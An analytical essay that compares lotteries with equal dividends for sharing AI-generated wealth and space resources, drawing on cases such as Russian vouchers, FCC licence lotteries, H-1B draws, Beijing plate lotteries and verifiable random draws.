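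No government could issue such tickets today, because none owns what the tickets would promise. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body as territory. Salter (2026) reports in *How do we settle the final frontier?* that in November 2026 the White House proclaimed the solar system open to development and permanent settlement by Americans. Salter thinks private settlements may be easier to reconcile with international law than public ones. If so, the first people to arrive could have a stronger legal position than any future body that tried to divide space equally.

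### Can present wealth buy the future?

Landymore (2026) reports in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies* that Leopold Aschenbrenner, the founder of the AI investment firm Situational Awareness, said he was saving money to buy entire galaxies.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* explains why present fortunes might matter so much. If AI does all the work, nobody can get rich by taking a good job or starting a company. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advisers, everyone's savings grow at the same rate, so someone who starts out a thousand times richer than a neighbour will stay a thousand times richer. Tickets to space would be a rare chance to change relative wealth, but the rich could buy those too.

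Critics of the plan point to Russia's voucher privatisation. From October 1992, the Russian government offered every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles for a fee of 25 roubles. People could exchange it for shares in state companies, put it into an investment fund or sell it. Many sold theirs, usually for between a few dollars and about $20. Within a decade, a few businessmen controlled much of the country's most valuable industry.

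The vouchers were only part of the cause. Managers and workers could buy large stakes in their own firms on favourable terms, so much of the stock never reached the general public. In 1995 and 1996 the government also handed stakes in major oil and metals companies to a few banks as security for loans that it then failed to repay. A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented that. But the vouchers were badly designed for wide ownership. They expired in mid-1994, so people had to decide quickly. Few could tell what the companies were worth, and many families needed cash because high inflation had wiped out their savings.

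Defenders of tradable tickets can reply that there may not be enough money on Earth to buy up space, as the Alignment Forum commenter suspected. All the assets on Earth are worth roughly $500 trillion, or about $62,500 per person. If people refused to sell for less than that, a buyer with $1 trillion could get the tickets of only 16 million people, or 0.2% of humanity. If they accepted $1,000 each, the same sum would buy the tickets of a billion people, an eighth of humanity.

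The reply therefore depends on the price, and there are reasons to expect a low one. Billions of tickets would come onto the market at once. A ticket may not produce anything useful for a very long time, and people who doubt that anyone will honour it would accept less. But the citizen's dividend in this scenario would make everyone rich enough that few people would have to sell to pay for food or rent. Most sellers could therefore hold out for more, although large fortunes would have grown too.

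A very low price would also be risky for buyers, because a government a thousand years from now could declare the sales unfair and cancel them. Georgia's legislature cancelled the Yazoo land sales after one year, although the courts later sided with people who had bought in good faith.

### Copies, governments and distant galaxies

Holding some of space back for later gives a share to people who are not yet born, but it also creates a way to cheat. By the time of the second release, people may be able to copy themselves as digital minds. If each copy got a ticket, someone who made eight billion copies in a world of eight billion other people would hold about half the tickets. The rules could treat all copies of a person as one entrant. People could still gain tickets more slowly by raising a great many children to share their aims, and a rule against that would be much harder to justify.

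A government could also seize its citizens' tickets. One that seized the tickets of 1.4 billion people would hold 17.5% of the first release. If it kept that share permanently, the result would be much worse than a dictatorship on Earth, since vastly more people could eventually live under its rule than are alive today. Issuing tickets directly to individuals would help a little, but letting people claim them later, after they left the country or the government fell, would help more.

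Some readers of the plan worry even about tickets that stay with individuals. On the Alignment Forum, a critic objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. AI Futures Project would ban slavery and torture everywhere, though it acknowledges in its supplement that advanced AI may have to work out exactly what such bans cover. The critic thought the bans were far from enough. Another commenter replied that people have fought over religion for centuries, and that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most alternatives. This commenter also assumed that dogmatic settlers would change their views within a few thousand years, which may be too optimistic because a settler could instruct an AI to keep the colony faithful forever.

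*On Owning Galaxies* makes a more basic objection, that superintelligence would wipe out existing institutions, including the property rights that today's investors are counting on. It argues that it would be strange for humans to survive by default, let alone as property owners. A reply grants that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, but defends the survival of property rights as one of many scenarios worth considering. Lottery tickets have value only if AI obeys the rules, and planning a lottery does nothing to make that more likely, except by reducing the incentive to race.

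Enforcement would be difficult even with obedient AI. If someone seized another person's galaxy, its neighbours might take millions of years to find out and respond. AI Futures Project suggests that every probe could carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that stops its colony from taking others' resources. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea. The nightwatchman would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony, would copy itself onto every probe that left, and could enforce contracts between star systems.

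Forethought, a research organisation, acknowledges several drawbacks. A bad set of rules could become permanent, a bug shared by every nightwatchman would endanger every colony, and people would live under surveillance. Using different designs would protect against a shared bug but increase the chance that at least one design is faulty. Forethought would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code. The lottery therefore depends on providing that guarantee, which is much harder than dividing space fairly.

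### Who would want a chance at everything?

The computer scientist Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, has compared an equal share of everything with a tiny chance of controlling everything. Which is better depends on what a person wants.

The reachable universe contains roughly as much ordinary matter as 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way, or 2.5 for each of 8 billion people. The table compares how three people would fare under three ways of dividing it. The first values every extra galaxy as much as the last, the second wants one galaxy and has no use for more, and the third has a project that needs 20 galaxies and is worthless with fewer.

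| Division | Average number of galaxies, for someone who values each equally | Chance of getting one galaxy | Chance of getting twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 galaxies for everyone | 2.5 | certain | none |
| 20 galaxies each for a billion winners | 2.5 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8 |
| Everything for one winner | 2.5 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 8 billion |

The person who values every galaxy equally might be a utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible, since a second galaxy could hold as many as the first. On these numbers, the lottery neither helps nor harms this person. It helps only if large holdings are more productive than small ones, as they are for the person who needs twenty galaxies. Even then, as with the grain mill, the best prize is no larger than the project needs.

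Almost everyone else is like the person who wants one galaxy, or would be content with far less. A galaxy the size of the Milky Way has more than 100 billion stars. For people with ordinary wants, swapping a guaranteed share for a 1 in 8 billion chance would be a terrible deal, for the same reason that the million-dollar ticket is usually worth less than the dividend.

Some critics of the Epilogue think that people in the far future will want less ordinary things. Each extra mansion soon adds little, but energy might provide extra years of life or thought almost without limit, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. Unequal holdings would then be more serious, and the value people place on resources would be closer to proportional to the amount they have. Even so, few would trade a certain life of billions of years for a 1 in 8 billion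 chance of a longer one.

People who want different things can trade. Someone with 2.5 galaxies who needs only one could sell the other 1.5 to someone who values them all, and both would be better off. A market in tickets allows this without forcing anyone to gamble, which is a good argument for letting people sell.

The table also leaves out what the other owners do. A utilitarian who cares about happy lives everywhere has to consider who wins, because a single random winner could fill the universe with misery, while bad owners under equal division would control only their own shares.

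Researchers at Forethought also argue for spreading power widely because it helps provide goods that many people value. Suppose a thousand people own one galaxy each, and each values a galaxy spent on some shared cause, such as preserving knowledge, at 1% of a galaxy of their own. Nobody would give anything alone. If they all agree to give half, each loses half a galaxy, and the cause gets 500 galaxies, which each person values as much as five of their own. If one person had won all thousand galaxies in a lottery, that person would give nothing, because each galaxy given away would be worth only a hundredth as much to them as one they kept.

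The example assumes that each extra unit of private wealth is worth as much to its owner as the last. If its value instead fell as fast as the logarithmic measure used earlier implies, a single owner would be so rich that they would give up little by donating, and they would fund the cause as generously as the thousand owners together. Spreading power therefore helps most when people's selfish wants keep growing with their resources, and those people would also mind a lottery least. The advantage also requires that the owners can make a binding agreement. Forethought thinks compulsory taxes might be the best way to pay for public goods on the scale of a galaxy.

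### Donor lotteries

Some people already choose this kind of gamble. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, have run donor lotteries since 2016. Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano organised an early one with a pot of about $45,000. In a later round, Adam Gleave won the right to allocate $100,000 and published a report explaining his choices.

Suppose 20 donors put $5,000 each into a pot, and one of them, drawn at random, decides which charities receive the $100,000. Each donor still directs $5,000 on average, but only the winner has to research charities. If 40 hours of research would make a gift 20% more effective, it would add the equivalent of $1,000 to a $5,000 gift, or $25 an hour, but $20,000 to a $100,000 gift, or $500 an hour.

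The lottery works because studying charities takes about as long for a small gift as for a large one. The good a donation does also grows roughly in proportion to its size, since a charity that has helped 100 people can usually help the next 100 about as well. The benefit of spending on personal wants doesn't grow this way, so a donor who needed the $5,000 for rent would be foolish to enter.

This suggests a limited use for lotteries in distributing AI money. A government could pick a few thousand citizens at random and let each direct $1 million to public causes. The winners would have time to study the options and would not get richer themselves. This would avoid most of the objections to creating millionaires, but lobbyists would quickly find the winners, and taxpayers might reasonably ask why a random stranger should choose for them.

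### Share lotteries in India

India has used lotteries to allocate company shares for years. When a company first sells shares to the public, it reserves some for small investors, and applications often far exceed supply. Santosh Anagol, Vimal Balasubramaniam and Tarun Ramadorai (2018) studied about 1.5 million applicants in *Endowment Effects in the Field*. Under the rules at the time, the draws worked like this:

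1. Investors applied for one or more lots, the smallest amount they could buy. Take a company whose lots are 150 shares, with small investors applying for 30 times as many shares as are available.
2. Dividing the shares in proportion would give someone who applied for one lot only 5 shares.
3. Since nobody could receive less than a lot, a draw gave 150 shares to one in 30 of these applicants. The others got their money back.
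4. Someone who applied for ten lots was due 50 shares, also less than a lot, and had a one in three chance of 150.

This was a weighted lottery that favoured people who could afford larger applications. Later rules gave small applicants the same chance of receiving a lot however much they applied for.

Winners paid the offer price, so their prize was the chance to profit if the shares rose when trading began. Losers could then buy the same shares on the market, and winners could sell. About 62% of winners still held the shares at the end of the first month of trading, while only about 1% of losers had bought any. The two groups should soon have owned the shares at similar rates if they had considered only whether the shares were worth the market price. A large gap remained two years later, and it persisted even among people who traded often.

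Anagol and colleagues attribute much of this to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they own it. In *Learning from Noise* (2021), they also found that winners whose new shares rose later traded more in other companies' shares, even though their gain was due to luck.

This partly answers the worry about Russian vouchers. Many people given shares in AI firms might keep them for years, even without a ban on selling. But the Indian investors had savings and brokerage accounts, and their lots were worth only about $100 to $150. A family in debt that received $20,000 of AI shares would have a much stronger reason to sell. More than a third of the Indian winners also sold within about a month, so habit alone would not keep ownership equal for long.

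The Indian system is a poor argument for distributing AI shares by lot. It uses a draw because the rules set a minimum lot size and tiny holdings cost a lot to administer. A share can be divided into very small fractions in digital records. If the $7 trillion fund in the Sanders bill gave its shares to individuals, each of 335 million people could receive about $20,900 worth. Blocks of $1 million would go to only 7 million people, or one in 48.

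One advantage of giving out shares in blocks is that someone with $1 million in a company has more reason to study how it is run and to vote. But small owners can appoint someone to vote their shares together, much as the bill's commission would vote the public's shares. That would spread influence among 335 million people instead of 7 million.

### Selling freely, waiting or never selling

Letting people sell freely gives them the most choice straight away. They can pay off a debt or avoid having all their wealth in one company, and someone who wants one galaxy can trade with someone who wants many. But people may sell before they know what they have, as many Russians did with their privatization vouchers, and their children may then inherit neither the asset nor the money.

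A waiting period before people can sell gives prices time to settle. Russia's vouchers instead had an expiry date, which pushed people to decide. AI Futures Project raises the idea of a waiting period for space tickets but considers even that somewhat paternalistic. The rule would also have to cancel early deals, or a buyer could pay today for a ticket that the seller promises to hand over in ten years. A waiting period doesn't help people who are still poor when it ends, so it is best combined with a cash dividend that pays for ordinary needs in the meantime.

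Some critics of the Epilogue want to ban all sales of a claim, and also to ban using it as security for a loan or leasing it for a thousand years. They argue that people already cannot sell themselves into slavery, that most countries ban the sale of organs, and that Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits. These rules protect people from losing something they cannot do without. That reasoning might justify a ban on selling a galaxy if owning it determined how long someone lived, but it probably does not justify a ban on selling a share in a chip company.

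The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 is an example of shares that people cannot sell. The US Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims by transferring about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new Native-owned corporations, and people enrolled in a corporation typically received 100 shares. The law banned sales for 20 years, and before the ban ran out, Congress extended it indefinitely unless a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. The ban has helped keep the corporations in Native hands, but shareholders cannot sell in an emergency or move their money elsewhere if a corporation does badly. People born after the law passed received no shares unless they inherited them, were given them, or belonged to a corporation that chose to issue more.

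Permanent ownership by one generation can exclude the next, even if nobody sells their shares. Setting aside shares for people born later would solve this, but every new share would dilute the existing ones. A public fund avoids the problem because a child becomes a beneficiary at birth, although citizens then depend on politicians to keep paying.

A sensible compromise for company shares would be to let people exchange their AI shares for a broad fund at any time but make them wait several years before taking out cash. They could reduce their risk without giving up ownership, and inertia might keep many of them invested after the wait. Selling space needs more caution, because nobody knows what a galaxy is worth and a sale could bind a family's descendants for billions of years. With short leases, owners with ordinary wants could earn income from the space they did not need and change their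 minds when the lease ended, while large buyers would have to keep paying for it.

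## How are lotteries gamed, and how far can it be prevented?

If an extra ticket is worth more than it takes to get, some people will try to get more tickets than the rules allow, and insiders may try to fix the draw. Organisers have found workable defences against most of these tricks, often only after an early version of a lottery went wrong.

### What an extra ticket is worth

Suppose a lottery's prizes are worth V in total and each entry takes money, time or effort worth c. With N entries, each one is worth V/N on average. While V/N is greater than c, someone can profit by adding another entry, so N grows until V/N = c. By then the entrants as a group have put in N × c = V, as much as the prizes are worth.

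In the AI example, V is $350 billion and every resident has one free entry, worth $1,045. Suppose nobody checked identities and a convincing fake cost $100. Cheats would profit by adding entries until there were 3.5 billion, more than nine fakes for every real person. By then they would have spent about $317 billion, and an honest person's chance of winning would have fallen from 1 in 957 to 1 in 10,000.

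Economists call this rent-seeking, which means spending resources to capture a prize without creating anything of value. Gordon Tullock modelled it as a contest in which each competitor's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. If n equal competitors each spend whatever is best for them, together they spend V × (n − 1)/n, where V is the value of the prize. Two competitors waste half the prize's value, and ten waste 90%. The Cato Institute's *Rent Seeking 101* describes Washington's lobbying offices as bids in such a contest, and a firm that loses does not get its bid back.

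Real lotteries usually waste less than the full value of the prizes, because people dislike risk and organisers can limit entries or punish cheats. An entry fee is less wasteful than paperwork, since the organisers can spend the money on something useful. But if they add the fees to the prizes, every entry is worth more than its fee, so the fee deters nobody.

### Application mills and mobile phone licences

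In the early 1980s, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to allocate licences for mobile phone networks, two in each of 734 local markets. It had always chosen between applicants through hearings, which were slow and highly political. The FCC asked Congress for the power to hold lotteries or auctions, but Congress allowed only lotteries, as Hazlett (1998) recounts in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*.

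The FCC used hearings for the first 30 markets and drew lots for the other 1,408 phone licences between 1984 and 1989. Each citizen could enter once per market, and every applicant had to show that it had the money and technical ability to build a network. These rules did little to limit the number of applicants, because businesses known as application mills prepared the engineering plans and financial documents. Thousands of supposed phone companies appeared, and the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, about 280 for each licence.

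Hazlett and the economist Robert Michaels estimated that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion, or $1,250 to $2,500 per application. More than 99% of the applications were for networks that the applicant would never build. The Treasury lost several times as much by giving the licences away, so the waste was far less than the value of the licences, V, perhaps because entries were limited.

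Many winners sold their licences to real phone companies. In 1989 a group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod and sold it for about $41 million. *Improper Selection of High-cost Producers in the Rent-Seeking Contest* (Palda, 1999) describes how such contests can also waste a licence on an inefficient firm when a rival would have used it better. Resale corrected much of this, but the public got none of the sale price.

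Congress authorised auctions in 1993. The first began in July 1994 and sold ten nationwide paging and messaging licences for $617 million in five days. By April 1996 winning bids totalled more than $20 billion, although some bidders later went bankrupt without paying.

A government could auction AI-related licences too, but auctioning a cash prize would be pointless, because the winning bid for $1 million would be about $1 million. A cash lottery has to limit the number of entries in some other way.

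### Duplicate entries for H-1B visas

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign workers for jobs that require a degree. Congress allows 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees, and the government holds a lottery when employers ask for more. Since 2020, employers have entered the lottery by submitting a short online registration for each worker. Each registration cost $10 at first.

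Several employers could register the same person, and the draw picked registrations, so a person with more registrations had a better chance. If each registration had a 25% chance, a person with five would have about a 76% chance of being selected. Some companies seem to have worked together to register the same people. Multiple registrations spread quickly, according to official counts from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

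| Year of the draw | Eligible registrations | People registered | Registrations per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 269,424 | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2021 | 301,447 | 235,435 | 1.28 |
| 2022 | 474,421 | 356,633 | 1.33 |
| 2023 | 758,994 | 450,354 | 1.69 |
| 2024 | 470,342 | 443,108 | 1.06 |

DHS's figure of 118,026 people for 2020 is probably an error, since it would mean more duplication in the first year than at the peak. Employers submitted 780,884 registrations in 2023, including ineligible ones.

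Before the 2024 round, the government changed the H-1B draw to select people, so each worker counts once however many employers register them (DHS, *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity*, 2024). Every employer that registered a selected worker may apply for the visa, and the worker can choose among them. Each worker must use a single passport or travel document. Officials can reject an application if someone registered the same person under different details.

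DHS removed the advantage of multiple registrations rather than banning them, since a person can have several genuine job offers. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of registrations beyond one per person fell from about 309,000 to 27,000, while the number of people registered fell by less than 2%.

The next change weighted the lottery by wage. Since February 2026, under DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), a worker gets one to four entries, depending on how the offered wage compares with others for the same job in the same area. An employer could now cheat by offering a high wage for a job that takes up only a few days a month, or by registering a worker at a highly paid location where they would rarely work. DHS therefore counts only the lowest wage level when a worker has several jobs, locations or registrations.

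In the first weighted H-1B draw, 17.7% of selected registrations were at the lowest wage level, according to SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap*, whereas that level had made up about 28% of applications in earlier years. But registrations also fell from 343,981 in 2025 to 211,600 in 2026, which immigration lawyers in Bloomberg Government's *Workers’ H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* attributed mainly to a $100,000 charge on some new H-1B workers. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the weighting from that of the charge. In August 2026, DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every visa application under the cap. Employers pay such a charge only if they win, so it discourages those who value the visa at less than the charge and makes the lottery more like a sale.

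An AI lottery that gave extra tickets to displaced workers would have a similar problem. With the weights used earlier, someone who falsely claimed to have lost a job to AI would gain four tickets, worth about $2,980 a year. A friendly employer could supply the dismissal letter. A dividend with the same weights would create the same incentive to cheat.

### Beijing's car plates

Beijing began rationing new car licence plates by lottery in 2011 to reduce traffic and pollution. A plate costs nothing to win, and each person can enter only once per draw, so nobody has a reason to file hundreds of applications. Even so, the chance of winning fell from about 1 in 10 in early 2011 to less than 1 in 700 by the end of 2016, and 2.6 million entrants missed out that year.

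One reason the odds fell is that people entered before they wanted a car. Liu, Li and Shen estimate that households joined the lottery, on average, at least four years earlier than they would have bought a car without the limit. Each early entrant lowered everyone else's odds, which gave others a reason to enter early too. Early entry accounted for more than half of households' total loss from the lottery.

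Winners may not sell their plates, but *Restrictions on New Car Purchases*, from the Chinese business school CKGSB, reports illegal sales for as much as $33,000. Spouses could transfer plates to each other, and Beijing police have detained people who arranged sham marriages for this purpose.

Shanghai auctions its license plates instead. Li (2018), in *Better Lucky Than Rich*, compared the two cities and found one advantage for Beijing's lottery. People who would pay the most for a plate also tend to drive the most, so an auction leads to more driving. But many of Beijing's plates went to people who had little use for them, and the resulting loss exceeded the benefit by tens of billions of yuan in 2012.

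In a later survey, reported in *The Welfare Cost of Beijing's Lottery Policy*, losing entrants were willing to pay about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) on average for a license plate. That comes to 26 billion yuan for the 2.6 million people who missed out in 2016. Switching to an auction would bring a net gain of roughly 20 billion yuan, less than earlier estimates.

These sums measure what people would pay, so Saunders's objection to some auctions, that the rich outbid the poor, applies here too. Every winner has some use for money, so it doesn't go to waste the way a license plate can. Beijing's experience is therefore a warning mainly about lotteries for assets.

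### The programmer who rigged the draw

An insider who controls the numbers can rig a lottery even if every entrant is legitimate. Eddie Tipton was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for many American lotteries, and he wrote the software that picked the numbers as part of his job, as Boshart reported in 2017. Tipton added hidden code that made the results predictable on a few dates each year. Friends and relatives then bought tickets with the numbers he predicted.

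The scheme produced jackpots in Colorado, Wisconsin, Kansas and Oklahoma over several years. Every draw looked random, so nobody had reason to complain. Investigators found Tipton because someone tried to collect a prize of more than $14 million in Iowa without revealing who had bought the ticket, according to The Gazette. By then 37 states and US territories used the association's number generators, Fortune reported in *Lottery probe expands* (2015).

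Iowa's Supreme Court overturned Tipton's first conviction in 2017, partly because the time limit on one charge had expired (Hanson, 2017, *Court says verdict in Iowa lottery rigging case was flawed*), but Tipton had already agreed to plead guilty. A judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison. Bitdefender's *Man gets 25 years in prison for Iowa lottery fraud* quotes a complaint about "the lack of interest in actually examining the program".

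An AI lottery would be easier to steal from unnoticed. An insider who put 100 accomplices among the 350,000 winners would steal $100 million, but everyone else's chances of winning would fall by only about 0.03%, which nobody could detect by looking at the odds.

### A draw that anyone can check

Cryptographers have a good solution to this problem, which removes the need to trust the person running the machine. A publicly verifiable draw works as follows:

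1. The organisers close the entry list and publish it, with a code in place of each name so that entrants can find themselves. They also publish the list's fingerprint, a short number that would change completely if anyone altered a single entry.
2. They publish the exact rule for choosing winners. A simple rule combines each entry's code with one random number, puts the result through a standard scrambling formula, and pays the 350,000 entries with the lowest scores.
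3. They announce where the random number will come from before it exists. It could be the number that a public service such as drand will release at noon on a certain day. Several organisations generate drand's numbers jointly, so none of them can predict or choose a number alone.
4. Once the number appears, anyone can run the published rule on the published list and check that they get the same winners.

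The list has to be final before the random number is known. Otherwise officials could try different codes for a friend until one won, which would take about a thousand attempts. They also need a fixed rule for what happens if the source of the random number fails, or a corrupt official could report a technical fault and repeat the draw until the people they favored won.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has for many years chosen its nominating committee by publishing the list of volunteers and using random numbers from sources such as future state lottery results to draw from it. Tipton's case shows the risk of relying on one such source. Combining several solves this, because one source that hasn't been rigged is enough to make the result unpredictable, as long as nobody who controls another source can see its number before setting their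 own.

A verifiable draw lets everyone watch, whereas only a few people could watch Georgia's two public drums. It guarantees that the organisers followed the rule, but it cannot show whether the names on the list belong to real people.

### False identities under a lottery and a dividend

A Sybil attack means entering a scheme many times under false or duplicate identities. A far-future version would be copied digital minds with a ticket each. In the running example, a false identity is worth about $1,045 a year on average under either scheme.

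The lottery is much cheaper to police than the dividend because only the winners collect anything. If a thorough check, with an interview and original documents, costs $1,000 per person, checking 350,000 winners would cost $350 million a year, or 0.1% of the fund. Checking all 335 million recipients of the dividend would cost $335 billion, nearly all of the first year's money. Oregon's Medicaid lottery saved money in a similar way by checking eligibility only after the draw.

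If one false identity gets onto the list for every ten real people, an unchecked dividend falls to about $950 per person and the cheats collect roughly $32 billion. Under the lottery, if the checks catch nine out of ten false winners and the organisers redraw those prizes, the cheats keep about $3.5 billion. Most would probably not bother to enter, because their tickets would almost never pay out.

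The comparison makes the lottery look slightly better than it should, because a government has to verify someone for a dividend only once. Over twenty years, the $1,000 verification would cost $50 a year. Tax and social security records also provide much of the verification. When the US government sent out emergency payments in the spring of 2020, the Government Accountability Office found that almost 1.1 million had gone to dead people. This was a conspicuous failure, but it involved less than 1% of the payments.

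Some frauds are also harder to notice in a lottery. Someone whose dividend is stolen will miss the money and complain, but someone whose ticket is stolen would expect to receive nothing anyway. Entrants can protect against this by looking up their code after each draw, but few people will check every year. A million-dollar prize is also worth a large bribe to the official who checks the winner, whereas a $1,045 payment is not. The organisers could have two inspectors from different offices examine each winner, which would still cost far less than checking everyone.

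### Proving that someone is a person

A global scheme would be much harder to protect. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity documents, and no authority holds a list of everyone alive. AI has also made it cheap to produce convincing documents, faces and voices, so identity checks by video call are less reliable than they were.

Proof-of-personhood systems try to confirm that each account belongs to a different human being, without necessarily recording who that is. The best known is World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. A device called an Orb photographs a person's eyes and turns the pattern of each iris into a code. If the code does not match anyone already enrolled, the person receives a digital credential. They can then use cryptography to prove they hold a valid credential without revealing which one.

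An iris scan at enrolment is a strong defence against one person enrolling a hundred times, but a weak one against someone who pays a hundred people to enrol and hand over their credentials. Sellers in several countries have offered World accounts for a few dollars each. If each account came with a yearly payment or lottery ticket, the price would rise, and more people would come under pressure to sell. Asking the winner to return for a second scan would help, because the buyer's eyes would not match the account. But the seller could still collect the prize and give the buyer most of it.

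Iris scanning carries considerable privacy risks. People can't change their irises as they can a stolen password, so a leak could identify them for life. World says that the Orb deletes its images by default and that several organisations hold the codes in pieces, so none of them can read a code alone. Regulators have often been unconvinced. Spain ordered the project to stop collecting data in 2024, Brazil barred it from paying people for scans in 2025, and Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. By mid-2025 World had verified over 12 million people, about 0.15% of humanity. In 2026 it is still much too small to serve as the entry list for a global lottery.

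Strict identity checks can also shut out the people a scheme is meant to reach. India has enrolled more than a billion people in Aadhaar, an identity system that uses fingerprints and iris scans. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found that requiring Aadhaar for subsidised food in the state of Jharkhand did not reduce fraud on average at first, and that people who had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less.

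A lottery needs to check only the winners' identities, and this advantage is greatest at a global scale. An equal share of $350 billion would be about $44 a year for each person, so even a $5 fingerprint or iris scan would use up more than a tenth of the first payment. A global lottery could let people enter with a name and a witness's signature, without a scan. Each winner would then have a year to prove who they were, and the organisers would pay for the documents and the journey. At $2,000 per winner, that would cost $700 million, or 0.2% of the fund.

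## Would people accept a lottery when AI wealth is concentrated?

Nobody seems to have polled the public about sharing AI gains by lottery. The nearest evidence is research on lotteries used for other purposes and polls about public ownership of AI companies. Acceptance would depend on whether people think a draw is fair, whether they trust whoever runs it, and whether prizes satisfy people who object to a few owners controlling AI.

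### Coin tosses and hospital beds

*Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) reports ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students. In the first, a young man and an old woman both need the only free intensive care bed after a car crash. The man caused the crash, and the woman has fewer years left to live. In one group, 59% said the reasons for saving each of them were equally strong. When the researchers asked another group what the doctors should do, only 17% chose to toss a coin.

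Acceptance depended heavily on how the draw was described. In a later experiment with the same two patients, 30% accepted tossing a coin, 67% accepted using "a random device" and 78% accepted giving both an equal chance, although a coin toss fits all three descriptions. A poll that asked Americans about an "equal chance" of AI wealth would probably find much more support than one that described a machine picking 350,000 names.

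Students were more willing to accept a coin toss when little was at stake, such as when two friends could not choose between a play and a concert. Its average rating also rose from 3.7 to 5.5 out of 10 when the doctor choosing between patients was distantly related to one of them. This fits Stone's argument that lotteries are useful for keeping bad reasons out of decisions, though 5.5 is still a lukewarm rating.

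Surveys of the general public have found similar reluctance. Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery or Triage*, asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Half read that a lottery would pick the nurses, and half that an independent committee of doctors would. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the lottery 37 and the committee 61. Americans gave the lottery 50, the highest score among the rich countries, but still rated the committee higher, at 64. The description may have favoured the committee by implying that its members could tell which nurses would benefit most. *Public voices on tie-breaking criteria and underlying values in COVID-19 triage protocols*, a review of research on intensive care, also found weak support for random choice, mostly as a last resort for breaking ties.

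Weighted draws may be more popular. Yang, Melkonyan and Safra (2025), in *Fairness preferences over allocation of scarce medical resources*, surveyed 301 people over three years about two patients of different ages. Only 17% wanted equal odds, while 63% favoured the younger patient and 20% the older one. Yang and colleagues conclude that the public strongly supports lotteries whose odds reflect the strength of people's claims.

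People may also object to a lottery because they think an AI clever enough to produce the wealth should be able to work out who should get it. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a survey about what to do when several machine-learning models disagree about the same person. Participants strongly disliked choosing at random, perhaps because they assumed that a system that learns could find the best answer.

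### Housing by lot in Rio de Janeiro

Brazil's *Minha Casa, Minha Vida* programme is the closest real case to the AI lottery. It sells new homes to poor families for as little as a tenth of their value, and local governments choose the buyers by lottery. Bueno, Nunes and Zucco (2024), in *Benefits by Luck*, studied the draws in Rio de Janeiro. Between 2009 and 2017, about 713,000 people entered at least one draw, and the city selected about 45,000 of them. That is 6%, close to the 5% who would win a million dollars over fifty years of the AI lottery.

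The city made cheating difficult by publishing every entrant's name with a number and taking the winning numbers from the federal lottery, which holds its draws in public.

Almost everyone surveyed liked the programme, but only 45% of people who had recently lost called the lottery a just way to choose. Recent winners were 22 percentage points more likely to say so. Among people who had entered about eight years earlier, 39% of losers called it just, and winners were only 5 points ahead. Since only luck separated winners from losers, people must have judged the draw partly by what they got from it. Scientists in New Zealand did the same when a funding body awarded research grants by lottery. According to a study that Bueno and colleagues cite, 78% of winners supported the lottery, against 44% of losers.

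In 15 longer interviews, only two entrants in Rio mentioned rumours of rigging. The more common complaint was that the draw ignored how badly people needed a home. Others disliked not knowing when, or whether, their turn would come.

Bueno and colleagues then described an imaginary housing programme to 2,000 people across Brazil. The programme was open only to poor families, and each respondent read about one of three ways of choosing among them.

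| How the programme chooses | Share who call the method just | Share who say the programme improves lives |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest need | 81% | 90% |
| Longest wait | 72% | 87% |
| Lottery | 55% | 71% |

The lottery made people think less of the whole programme. It also did almost nothing to convince them that selection would be honest, since about a fifth of respondents expected political connections to help whether the programme used a lottery or a test of need.

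Bueno and colleagues suggest that lotteries may be easier to accept when everyone has the same claim, as with vaccines or school places. AI gains might qualify, because the usual argument for sharing them is that every member of the public has an equal stake. But when the gains are money, equal stakes are also a reason to prefer the dividend.

### Polls on public ownership of AI companies

Americans seem to favour public ownership of AI companies much more than a lottery. In its *June 2026 AI Survey*, Verasight (2026) asked 1,690 adults about a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". Support was 69% among the randomly chosen half who read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and 64% among those who read that the senator was Bernie Sanders. Even with Sanders named, 48% of Republicans were in favour.

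This support may be soft, because most supporters chose "somewhat support" and the question had no option for people who were unsure. Another question in the same survey, about whether to trust the government or Anthropic on the safety of a model, did have that option, and 56% chose it. The stock question also left out what the fund would do with its money, so the answers are evidence of support for public ownership but not for any way of paying out the money.

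In a different poll that month, respondents selected the AI policies they wanted from a list. The most popular was a tax that would pay for a dividend, which 39.9% selected, according to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026).

None of the 17 questions in the June survey was about a lottery, but one asked whether various industries do more harm than good. Of respondents, 37% said AI companies do and 60% said casinos do. A lottery paid for by AI companies might suffer from the reputations of both.

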